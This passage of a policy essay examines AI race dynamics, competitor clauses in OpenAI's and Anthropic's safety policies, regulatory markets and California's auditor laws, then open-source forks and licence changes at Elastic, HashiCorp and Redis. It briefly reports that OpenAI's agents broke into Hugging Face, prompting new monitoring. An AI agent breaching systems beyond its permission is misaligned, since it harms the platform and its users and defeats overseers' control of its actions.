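The model also assumes a single prize and a single winner. *To regulate or not* (2019) treats the race as a series of rounds in which careful developers pay more and move more slowly, while the risk falls only on careless developers. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which players also bore their own risk. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind whose risk could build up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also came from early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear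 of falling behind. Pairs playing for small stakes are weak evidence about companies, but these players had more reason to be careful than a developer whose accidents hurt strangers.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that where many developers could each release a dangerous system, the least cautious may decide the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. It also warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, secrecy usually makes the race safer, though they admit that it can undermine the trust rivals need to reach an agreement.

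### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have allowed for a race to the bottom in their own safety policies. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for models that reach its "High" threshold, and even during development for those that reach "Critical". When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment and to check that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

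Under such a clause, a company can lower its standards in response to a careless rival, as long as they stay above the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks.

In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed the company's Astra model as the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and required stronger safeguards for it. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework, which contains the exception. OpenAI tightened its safeguards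 that summer because of its own accident and its own model's abilities.

Anthropic's policy has changed more. According to GovAI, the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, but Anthropic reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. The February 2026 rewrite replaced the general promise with narrower ones, some of which depend on what competitors do.

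Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Version 3.4 (2026), contains two of these commitments, which apply to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead, it will delay development as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will "meet or exceed" their overall efforts to reduce risk.

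The promise to match careful competitors could help maintain a strict standard, because each company would know that the others would keep to it as long as it did. But the promise depends on strong evidence about every competitor. If there were five, and Anthropic had an independent 80 per cent chance of getting good evidence about each, it would have evidence about all of them only about a third of the time. The promise about a lead closely matches the race model, in which a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead.

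The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewritten policy broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. In the policy's text, Anthropic replies that it would strongly consider a pause even where none of the competitor clauses applies.

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The delay was six weeks, and Amodei said he could extend it in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is evidence that a company can slow down while its rivals carry on, but six weeks is short, and the pause does not show that a company running behind would do the same.

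### One body for everyone

Anthropic concludes in its policy that the best way to implement its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant frontier developers. In the regulators' dilemma, a single authority over both countries would remove the gain from undercutting, because a developer could not move somewhere with looser rules.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked at the history of other international regimes to see when centralisation works. They found that one institution with wide authority has more influence over states than several small ones. It is also more efficient, because governments do not have to pay for delegations to many forums that do overlapping work. This matters most to poorer countries, which cannot afford to attend them all.

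Cihon and colleagues concede serious drawbacks. A central institution may be slow to adapt and brittle, as Kerry and colleagues also feared. It may also struggle to win members if its rules are strict.

Suppose ten countries each host one equally dangerous developer. A strict treaty that removes 80 per cent of a developer's risk attracts five countries, and a milder one that removes half attracts all ten. If no developer moves, the strict treaty cuts the total risk by 40 per cent and the mild one by 50. If the developers under the strict treaty move to the other five countries, the strict treaty doesn't reduce the risk at all. A central body that cannot bring in the lax countries therefore does little to stop the race to the bottom.

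Cihon and colleagues argue that whether centralisation is better depends on how the institution is designed, and they suggest watching the existing patchwork to see whether it is "self-organising or simply inadequate".

### Whether the race is a choice

Others who fear a race to the bottom argue that no country has to join one. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He finds this belief in both the US and China. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law, and in 2023 China dropped a blanket licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI.

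Abiri argues that deregulating to get ahead in AI makes sense only if moving faster produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than rushing takes away. He rejects all three assumptions. On a popular ranking of chatbots by users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025, although the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China. He attributes this to falling costs, openly released models and researchers changing employers. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. If he is right, a country that deregulates accepts a lasting danger in exchange for a lead of a few months.

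The regulators' dilemma makes his point about short-lived leads more precise. Suppose a fifth of the damage falls on the host, and a lax country attracts its neighbour's developer for only part of the period, after which the developer goes home and follows strict rules again. Undercutting a strict neighbour is then worthwhile only if the advantage lasts more than a third of the period. If it lasts less than an eighth, strict rules are better even against a lax neighbour. In between, each country does best by copying the other, so the outcome depends largely on what each expects the other to do.

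Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that the usual case for racing, which treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, gets the payoffs wrong, because people overestimate the gains and because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. If they are right, the countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma, though leaders who believe they are will act as if they were.

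Abiri's evidence on leads is weaker than it appears. Some of the gaps he cites come from tests on which the best models already scored close to full marks, which automatically shrinks the differences between them. He also accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if even a one-year lead were decisive. That could happen if AI systems began to improve their successors with little human help, because a small lead might then widen instead of closing. Amodei wants legislation to set speed limits that would prevent this, and without them the incentive to race could return in full.

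## The case for choice above a common minimum

A common minimum is a rule that applies whichever rule-maker a company chooses. The speed limits that Amodei wants legislators to set would be one, and the federal standards that Cary proposed for company law would have been another. Supporters accept that companies will shop for lenient rules, and they want rule-makers to compete only above the minimum.

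In the earlier example, three rule-makers each missed 20 per cent of dangerous flaws, and a developer that needed only one approval got a flaw through 48.8 per cent of the time. If the government licensed only rule-makers that miss 5 per cent or less, the figure would fall to 14.3 per cent at most. That is still nearly three times the risk from a single try. To remove the rest of the gain from shopping around, the government would have to ensure that a model's failed test result carries over to the next rule-maker.

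### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, developed the fullest version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which expanded their 2020 paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that handing the job to industry standards bodies gives political decisions to people whom voters cannot remove. In 1836 a private institute could write safety standards for steam boilers without much controversy, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions on riverboats. People disagree much more about what counts as bias in hiring software. ISO/IEC 42001 does not settle such questions, because it lets each business choose its own objectives.

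Under this scheme, the government decides what result it wants and private regulators work out how to get it. The main example is the risk that someone uses a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government first sets a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. It then defines the outcome, such as high confidence that skilled attackers cannot use the model to make terrorists better at producing toxins. A group of experts decides which applicants can deliver that outcome and licenses several of them. Each developer must hire one of these companies and follow its requirements, but can choose which one and can switch. The experts keep checking the results and can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

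Private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, since the licence is supposed to set how much safety they deliver. Hadfield and Clark hope that the fees will attract investors and engineers to checking AI, much as profits attract them to building it. A private regulator of banks, for example, might write software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems.

The scheme can also work across borders without a treaty. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Some audit training data, some run statistical tests and one uses panels of people. One country licenses all seven, another refuses the panels, and a third refuses the training-data audits. A company that hires a regulator using statistical tests can sell in all three countries, so a regulator is worth more to its customers if its method satisfies the most demanding governments.

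### Ball's voluntary scheme

Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy oversight. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on their work but makes participation voluntary. Under it, a government commission would license private bodies, each of which would publish technical standards, audit developers once a year and certify those that pass. A certified developer could not be held liable in tort lawsuits, in which victims seek damages, for harm that users cause by misusing its models.

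Ball defends this protection by comparing AI to the telephone and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks courts would struggle to decide which misuses of something as general as intelligence a developer should have foreseen. Developers would lose the protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would not cover harm from a company's own use of its models, such as a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

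Ball's framework creates competition at two levels. Private bodies compete with one another for developers, and the whole scheme competes with existing tort law, which still governs anyone who doesn't join. Ball regards developers' choice between the scheme and tort law as a market test. But a developer will compare its own costs under each system, and those costs reflect harm to strangers only to the extent that the strangers could sue. Ball observes that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. The scheme's protection from tort suits is therefore worth most to rich companies, and a small, careless developer that nobody would bother to sue has little reason to join.

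Ball's main safeguard against a race to the bottom is that when the commission revokes a private body's licence, every developer the body certified loses its protection. Suppose a developer saves $2 million by choosing a lax body, the protection is worth $20 million to it, and each of the body's clients has an independent 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs the body its licence. A single client would expect to lose $1 million, which is less than it saves, so it would stay. With two clients, each would expect to lose $1.95 million, and both would still stay. With three, the expected loss rises to $2.85 million each, so the third would go elsewhere.

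The commission might be unwilling to revoke the licence of a body that certifies most of the industry, because doing so would remove protection from careful developers along with careless ones. The threat of revocation would then be weakest against a lax body that had become very large.

Ball also suggests rules to keep private bodies independent. Staff might have to sell their holdings in AI companies, people who had recently worked for a frontier developer could be barred from a body's board, and the law could cap the share of staff with industry experience. He accepts that the bodies need some people with industry experience for their expertise.

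The protection from lawsuits is the most doubtful part of the framework, because it weakens one of the few ways to make a developer pay for harm to people who never bought its product. Hadfield and Clark's proposal doesn't need it, since it requires developers to take part. Ball considers milder versions, in which the protection could end above a threshold, such as $500 million of damage, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

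### What legislators have adopted

California began with this milder version and then dropped it. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill's successive texts, an early version let the state's attorney general designate private bodies for renewable three-year terms. If one of them had certified a model that later injured someone, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". Fathom, which sponsored the bill, was one of Ball's employers when he wrote his framework.

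Legislators later removed the shield. By June 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to write two standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 813* (2026). The lower standard covered compliance with existing law, and the higher one was for systems that went well beyond it. AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it.

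Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much thinner law on 9 September 2026. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits the commission and its two standards. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also decide how to suspend or end a designation, considering factors such as conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses. Developers do not have to hire these organisations. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

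A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) describes the two laws as a framework for outside checks. California has adopted the licensing used in a regulatory market but not the required outcome or the obligation to buy a licensed organisation's services, so a developer that dislikes every designated organisation can do without one.

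ML Strategies, a government-relations firm, describes Illinois's S.B. 315 as the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models. The firm reports that President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that sets up only a voluntary framework for frontier models before release. Steptoe (2026), a law firm, tracks selected AI bills in Congress and on 3 August listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images published without consent.

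Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported on a draft from two House members, one from each party. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The federal rule would then be a maximum as well as a minimum, unlike the floor that Cary had in mind. If it proved too weak, no state could improve on it until the ban ended.

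In June 2026, Anthropic asked for something closer to a regulatory market. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, Amodei wanted a qualified third party to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Regulators could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would let developers choose their evaluator, but the evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer. It would also have to publish its own review of the developer's risk report.

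### A game of users, developers and regulators

No regulatory market for frontier AI is in operation, so the most direct evidence on how one might behave comes from models. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best move. In each round, a user decides whether to adopt an AI system, a developer decides whether to make it safe, and a regulator decides whether to be strict. The table shows the payoffs when the user adopts the system, using one set of the study's numbers. In the table, *r* is the fraction of the user's benefit that remains when the system is unsafe, and it is negative if the system does the user more harm than good.

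| Developer | Regulator | User's payoff | Developer's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Strict | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Lax | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Strict | 4*r* | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Lax | 4*r* | 4 | 4 |

If the user stays away, the user gets nothing, a safe developer loses the 0.5 it spent on safety, and a strict regulator loses the 0.5 it spent on enforcement. The regulator always does better by being lax, because it gets 4 whenever people use AI and strictness only lowers its payoff. Raising the fine on unsafe developers doesn't help, because no regulator stays strict enough to impose it.

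Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, the government pays regulators a bonus for catching unsafe developers. If the bonus is 2 and all users adopt, regulators benefit from being strict only while more than a third of developers are unsafe, and developers benefit from being safe only while more than a third of regulators are strict. The system can therefore cycle. Strict regulators lead developers to become safe, which leaves fewer bonuses to earn, so regulators relax and developers become unsafe again.

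The second remedy worked better. Users could see each regulator's reputation and refuse any system overseen by a lax one, so a lax regulator earned nothing. With these numbers, if developers are safe, being strict is more profitable than being lax once more than one user in eight checks reputations. The remedy fails when strictness is too expensive. If it costs 5 instead of 0.5, a strict regulator loses money even when every user adopts, and regulators become lax unless large bonuses occasionally draw some back. Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluating frontier models is already expensive because it needs costly hardware and scarce experts.

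This is encouraging for products that mainly endanger their own users, such as a medical chatbot. It is less encouraging for a model that could help someone else make a weapon, because a user who gets most of the benefit anyway (*r* close to 1) gains nothing by checking who regulates it. The second version of the game leaves out this problem because its users can check the regulator or avoid AI altogether, but cannot adopt it without checking.

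The study also matches developers with regulators at random, which leaves out the choice at the centre of a regulatory market. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that later models should let companies move to more favourable regulators. *Both eyes open* (2023) is closer to the proposal because its private regulators compete for AI companies, but it assumes a government that can make every company deploying advanced AI work with at least one of them. The paper warns against paying regulators only for catching unsafe behaviour, and recommends paying them regularly unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

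A lax regulator would still keep its pay under that rule as long as its clients happened to be safe. The government could catch it by planting flaws for it to find, instead of waiting for a careless developer to expose it. Hadfield and Clark similarly suggest that governments stress-test a private regulator's procedures.

### Measuring the minimum

The arrangement depends on the government's ability to measure safety. If it can, private regulators can win clients only by reaching the same standard at a lower cost. If it can't, the easiest way to cut costs is to test less, and price competition among regulators drives standards down.

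Accident rates may be good enough for self-driving cars, because there are many cars and accidents are fairly common, but they are nearly useless for rare disasters. Suppose that a government tolerates one catastrophe per thousand years of a model's use, and a careless private regulator approves models that are ten times as dangerous as that. If the regulator oversees four models for five years, there is an 82 per cent chance that no catastrophe will occur.

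Governments therefore have to rely on tests of the models themselves. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (September 2026) described building evaluations that measure what assessors intend as notoriously hard, and found little agreement on which risks matter most. Hadfield and Clark give a Chinese standard for generative AI as an example of a precise rule. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. An inspector can check this easily, but a model that passes may still give a dangerous answer to a more cleverly worded question.

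Hadfield and Clark reply that the minimum can begin as a general principle that experts apply case by case, with exact measures added as knowledge improves. This is reasonable, but in the early years the scheme would be only as good as the experts' judgement. They also concede that governments would still need their own technical staff, and a shortage of such staff is one of the problems the scheme was meant to get around.

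### Keeping the licensing authority independent

Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that a government unwilling to regulate companies will not regulate private regulators either. They cite as warnings the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

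They think their scheme would nevertheless make a government's job easier. The government would watch perhaps five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand AI companies, and would have several sources of information instead of one. The private regulators would also have a reason to report rivals that win business by cheating.

For frontier AI the saving is smaller, because there are only a handful of leading developers to watch. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that two or three companies could support a competitive market of regulators. A regulator with one or two large clients can hardly afford to lose one, so the low switching costs that keep prices down also give developers leverage over it. Selling to many countries would give regulators more clients, which is one reason Hadfield and Clark want a global market.

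Verifiers can also depend on AI companies for money. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with about $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California Senate's website. SB 813 lets an independent verification organisation charge market rates to the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. A company that dislikes the result can still hire a different organisation next time, and experiments on auditors' pay suggest that such arrangements matter.

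Ball tries to protect the authority itself by keeping its powers narrow. His commission could license private bodies, investigate them and revoke their licences, but it would have no broad power to make rules. This gives politicians and lobbyists less to fight over. It also means the commission could do little if every private body set a low standard without being negligent.

### Keeping companies within reach

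A common minimum doesn't work if companies can avoid it by moving to another country. Hadfield and Clark would attach it to the right to sell in a country, so a developer would need a licensed regulator to sell there, regardless of where it is based. Port authorities apply the same principle when they inspect foreign ships. This would ease the regulators' dilemma, because a lax country would no longer attract developers who want to sell in a strict one.

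A company can still give up the market. In the facial recognition example, one company keeps a regulator that one country refuses to license, and stays out of that country. If the product harms only people where it is sold, the country loses nothing by being strict. But it is still exposed to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, even if the model is not sold there. Proponents can answer that regulatory markets make leaving less attractive, because one private regulator can satisfy several governments, which spares a company the cost of complying with many separate regimes.

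Neither proposal deals well with open-weight models. Hadfield and Clark would apply the testing requirement to them before release, but concede that governments will struggle to control bad actors once powerful models spread and that other tools will be needed. Ball points out that anyone who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, often with little computing power. He thinks a governance scheme should aim for "a modicum of order" at the frontier, where the most capable models come from a few companies that governments can find.

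## Open-source forks: does the threat of a split change those in charge?

Open-source software is a good test of the case for exit because its licences give everyone the right to leave with a copy of the code. A project's maintainers decide which changes to accept and when to release a new version. Some are volunteers, and others work for a vendor, a company that controls the project and sells products or services built on it.

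### What a licence lets people take

Open-source licences set different conditions on reuse. Permissive licences, such as MIT, BSD and Apache, let people reuse the code in almost any product, including a closed one. Copyleft licences, such as the GPL and the LGPL, require people who change the code and share the result to pass on the same freedoms. The AGPL extends this duty to companies that let customers use a modified program over a network. Some vendors use source-available licences, under which they publish the code but restrict some uses, usually selling a competing service. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, doesn't count these licences as open source.

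A licence covers a project's code but leaves out much of what makes the project valuable. Robertson (2026), in *What can an open source fork keep, and what stays behind?*, compares seven forks by who kept the name, the web domain, the update channel and the right to change the licence. The name is often a trademark. Elastic, which makes the search software Elasticsearch, sued Amazon for using that name. After they settled, Elastic announced that its service was now the only one called Elasticsearch on Amazon's cloud. Maintainers and users can also stay with the original project.

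A vendor that wants stricter licence terms can apply them only to later versions of its code, because it can't withdraw an open licence from versions it has already released. People who object can fork the last open version. The vendor can change the licence on its own only if it controls the project and holds the necessary rights, for example because contributors signed over their copyright. Foster (2024) argues in *The New Dynamics of Open Source* that because these conditions are uncommon, a fork that began as a protest against a licence change is unlikely to change its own licence later.

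### How forks usually end

Gregorio Robles and Jesús González-Barahona studied 220 forked projects that Wikipedia mentioned in 2011. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner summarise the results in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?* (2020). The original and the fork both continued in 43.6 per cent of cases. Only the fork died in 29.8 per cent, only the original died in 13.8 per cent, and both failed in 8.7 per cent. The two merged in only 3.2 per cent, or about seven projects. Wikipedia rarely mentions forks that nobody used, so these figures probably make forking look more successful than it is.

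Zhou and colleagues searched GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, instead of relying on well-known cases. GitHub uses "fork" for any copy made by pressing a button on a project's page, but most people make one to propose a change to the original or just to keep a copy. To find hard forks, which someone intends to continue independently, the researchers looked for signs such as a new name, a year of activity or at least 100 changes of the fork's own. They then removed course projects, document collections and copies with fewer than three stars, which users give to show interest. This left 15,306 hard forks, or about one in 3,000 of the copies on GitHub. They checked 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes.

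Of these hard forks, 14,254 split from a project that was still active. The fork outlived the original in 51 per cent of these cases and did not outlive it in 44 per cent, while both were still active in the remaining 5 per cent. The high survival rate for forks may be misleading, because many GitHub projects are small and their owners might have dropped them anyway, and because the search left out forks that attracted almost nobody.

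Counting how many forks survive does not show whether the people in charge behaved differently, because a fork that failed may still have led them to change. Zhou and colleagues mention the split between libc and glibc, two versions of the basic library that Linux programs depend on. The glibc maintainers improved their version to win users back, and the fork failed. It counts as a dead fork in the statistics, although it improved the original. A project whose maintainers gave way as soon as someone threatened to leave would not appear in the statistics, because no fork would have happened.

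The interviews in the same study give some evidence of these hidden effects. Zhou and colleagues invited 242 developers and interviewed 18, only three of them solely as maintainers of an original project. More than half had first copied the code to contribute to the original, and split off after maintainers ignored or rejected their changes. One developer heard back from the original maintainers only after two months, when other people had become interested in the fork. A maintainer of an original project said he responded to problems promptly and tried to accept contributions so that people would have less need to fork.

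These accounts support the view that the right to fork makes maintainers more responsive, though we can't tell from 18 volunteers how common the effect is. The interviews also suggest that forking is a weaker form of protest than it used to be. Many developers saw their forks as serving different users, such as people who wanted a lighter version. Some hoped to merge again, but only about one hard fork in six ever exchanged code with the original.

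### What earlier leaders did

GCC, a program controlled by the Free Software Foundation, translates source code into instructions a computer can run. In 1997 developers frustrated by the foundation's slow, closed decision-making combined several experimental versions of GCC into a fork called EGCS, which soon moved ahead of the official version. In 1999 the foundation stopped developing its own version, adopted EGCS as the official GCC and put the fork's developers in charge.

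The company Joyent owned Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In late 2014 several leading contributors, unhappy with slow releases and Joyent's control, launched a fork called io.js with a more open decision-making process. Joyent agreed in 2015 to hand Node.js to an independent foundation, and the two projects merged later that year under a governance system much like the fork's.

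The leaders of XFree86, the display software on most Linux desktops, did not give way. In 2004 they adopted a licence incompatible with the GPL. Developers and companies quickly moved to a fork called X.Org, and work on XFree86 eventually stopped.

In each of these cases, those who left included people who did much of the work, and important users went with them. The Free Software Foundation and Joyent changed course only after their developers had left, so the cases are better evidence of the effect of an actual split than of a threatened one. They are also unusual, because few of the 220 forks ended in a merger.

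### Three companies that changed their licences

More recent forks have mostly been responses to vendors changing their licences. Elasticsearch searches large collections of text, Terraform sets up cloud servers from written instructions, and Redis holds data in memory for fast access. Their owners complained that other companies, often large cloud providers, made money from the software without doing a fair share of the work. Elastic moved Elasticsearch from an open licence to source-available ones in February 2021, and HashiCorp did the same with Terraform in August 2023. The company Redis followed in March 2024, although it had promised in 2018 that the program would always keep its BSD licence. *Freeriding and Rebellion* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026) describes a common pattern in which a vendor justifies the new licence by accusing others of freeriding, and the fork is a rebellion against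 it.

Amazon forked Elasticsearch as OpenSearch. Companies that used Terraform forked it as OpenTofu, and contributors to Redis forked it as Valkey, both under the Linux Foundation, a neutral non-profit. Foster counted the regular contributors to all six projects and looked up their employers. Regular contributors were those who made at least ten commits (sets of changes) to Elasticsearch or OpenSearch in the period, or at least five to one of the other projects.

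| Project | Period | Leading company's staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticsearch | Year before the licence change | 67 (Elastic) | 3 |
| Elasticsearch | Year after | 65 | 2 |
| Elasticsearch | Year to August 2024 | 99 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | First year | 7 (Amazon) | 2 |
| OpenSearch | Year to September 2024 | 40 | 6 |
| Terraform | Year before the licence change | 21 (HashiCorp) | 2 |
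| Terraform | Year after | 24 | 2 |
| OpenTofu | First year | 10 (Spacelift) | 21 |
| Redis | Year before the licence change | 6 (Redis) | 12 |
| Redis | Six months after | 7 | 0 |
| Valkey | First six months | 13 (Amazon) | 16 |

Elastic and HashiCorp had few outside contributors to lose. Redis lost all 12 of its regular outside contributors (those with at least five commits), who worked for companies such as Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson and had made 54 per cent of the commits in the year before the licence change. The data cover only six months after the change, so people had less time to reach five commits, but Foster found that the outsiders had indeed left. A few made one to three commits soon after the change, probably to finish work they had started.

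Valkey, a fork of Redis, began with experienced people, since 18 of its first 29 regular contributors had worked on Redis. By the end of its first year it had 52 regular contributors from 13 companies, according to Foster (2026) in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*. None of the 31 regular contributors to OpenTofu, a fork of Terraform, had contributed to Terraform before, so they had to learn the code as they went. They still released a stable version within five months. Determined users can thus start a working fork without any of the original developers, which makes a threat to leave more believable than the older cases suggest.

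The counts cover only code in each project's main repository and omit work such as planning and answering users' questions. They also miss most occasional contributors. Spacelift's *Terraform License Change (BUSL/BSL)* reports that the community's share of proposed changes to Terraform fell from 21 per cent in the month before the announcement to about 9 per cent in August and September 2023. Spacelift discloses that it sells a product that competes with HashiCorp's and helped to found OpenTofu. The comparison also covers only a few months.

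*Before and After the Switch* (Lumbard, Afzali and Link, 2026) covers Terraform and three other projects for a year before and a year after they changed licence. It found no mass exodus of the most active outside contributors, and overall activity was mostly stable or slightly lower. It suggests that a new licence may stall a community's growth. Redis is thus the exception among the projects researchers have compared, probably because outsiders did so much of its work.

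### Who changed back

In August 2023, Terraform users published a manifesto asking HashiCorp to restore an open licence and threatening to fork Terraform if it refused. More than 100 companies supported them. HashiCorp kept the new licence, and the group announced its fork ten days after publishing the manifesto.

The licence is still in place. IBM, which bought HashiCorp in February 2025, released Terraform 1.16 under the same terms in August 2026. Each version becomes open source four years after its release, so version 1.6.0, the first under the new licence, will do so in about October 2027. That delay was part of the licence from the start, not a concession to the fork. In April 2024 HashiCorp sent OpenTofu's developers a legal demand alleging that they had copied code from the restricted versions, which they denied. Spacelift, which has an interest in the dispute, acknowledges that companies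 using Terraform to run their own systems can carry on as before.

Elastic and Redis changed course by announcing that users could choose the AGPL as an alternative to their existing licences, Elastic in August 2024 and Redis in May 2025. Neither company returned to its earlier permissive licence. Elastic's offer covers only the free part of its code, according to ITPro's *Elastic returns to open source but can it regain the community's trust*.

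The companies' own accounts do not simply credit the forks with the two reversals. When Elastic announced the AGPL, its founder, Shay Banon, wrote that the company had changed its licence in 2021 "knowing it would result in a fork". He said the change had worked, because Amazon was now invested in its own version and customers no longer confused it with Elastic's. He denied that Elastic was backtracking.

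If Banon is right, Elastic wanted Amazon to leave, so the fork did not punish the company. The managers of the Nigerian railway likewise did not mind losing their most demanding customers. The fork would then explain the reversal, because once Amazon had its own software, Elastic could offer an open licence again at little risk.

Banon had reason to present the episode as a success, but some of the evidence fits his account. Elastic lost almost no outside contributors, and it waited three and a half years before offering an open licence again, which is a long time for a company under serious pressure. Even if he is right, Elastic may also have wanted to win back users who would not use software without an approved open licence. Foster used GitHub stars and copies as a rough measure of use and found that relicensed projects lost some users to the forks, especially Valkey and OpenTofu.

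Redis gives a similar explanation but admits more damage. In *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license*, its chief executive, Trollope (2025), wrote that the 2024 license change "achieved our goal" because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had hurt the company's relationship with the Redis community. Several Linux distributions, which package software for their users, also replaced Redis with the fork, Valkey. Linuxiac's *Welcome Back to the Open-Source Family, Redis* (2025) argues that Redis therefore lost the free exposure that comes from being the default choice.

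Another influence was Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of Redis, who rejoined the company in November 2024. He said he could not take credit for the new licence but hoped he had contributed a little. Trollope credits his guidance for the company's decisions. Sanfilippo returned in the same year that Redis lost its outside contributors, so the effects of the two events are hard to separate. The fork probably mattered more to Redis than to Elastic, because it took away most of the people who had been improving the program for free.

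Redis's return to open source may not bring back those who left for Valkey. The Stack's *Redis reverts to open-source* quotes Vadim Tkachenko of the database company Percona, who points out that many organisations forbid AGPL software. He expects Amazon and Google to stay with Valkey, which kept the permissive BSD licence. antirez (2025) says the two programs have diverged and will diverge further, but thinks most users don't care which one they have as long as the basic commands work.

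Another possible reason for the reversals is that the strict licences did not earn much. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, four companies that had relicensed software and had public accounts. Their revenue kept growing, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose a great deal after the change, Elastic's rose more modestly and HashiCorp's fell.

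If a strict licence brings in little extra money, a company gives up little by adding an open one, whether or not there is a fork. But RedMonk's analysis can't show this for Redis, which is private and not in the sample. The analysis covers only four companies, and we can't know how they would have done under their old licences. Confluent's figures begin only after its licence change. RedMonk discloses that Elastic, HashiCorp and MongoDB are its clients.

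Redis, which lost the most outside work, restored an open licence after 13 months. Elastic took three and a half years, and Terraform's owners still haven't done so after more than three years. This fits the idea that leaders give way only to people they depend on. The companies differ in other ways, including a change of owner at HashiCorp, so these three cases make the explanation plausible but don't prove it.

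### Cheap rewrites

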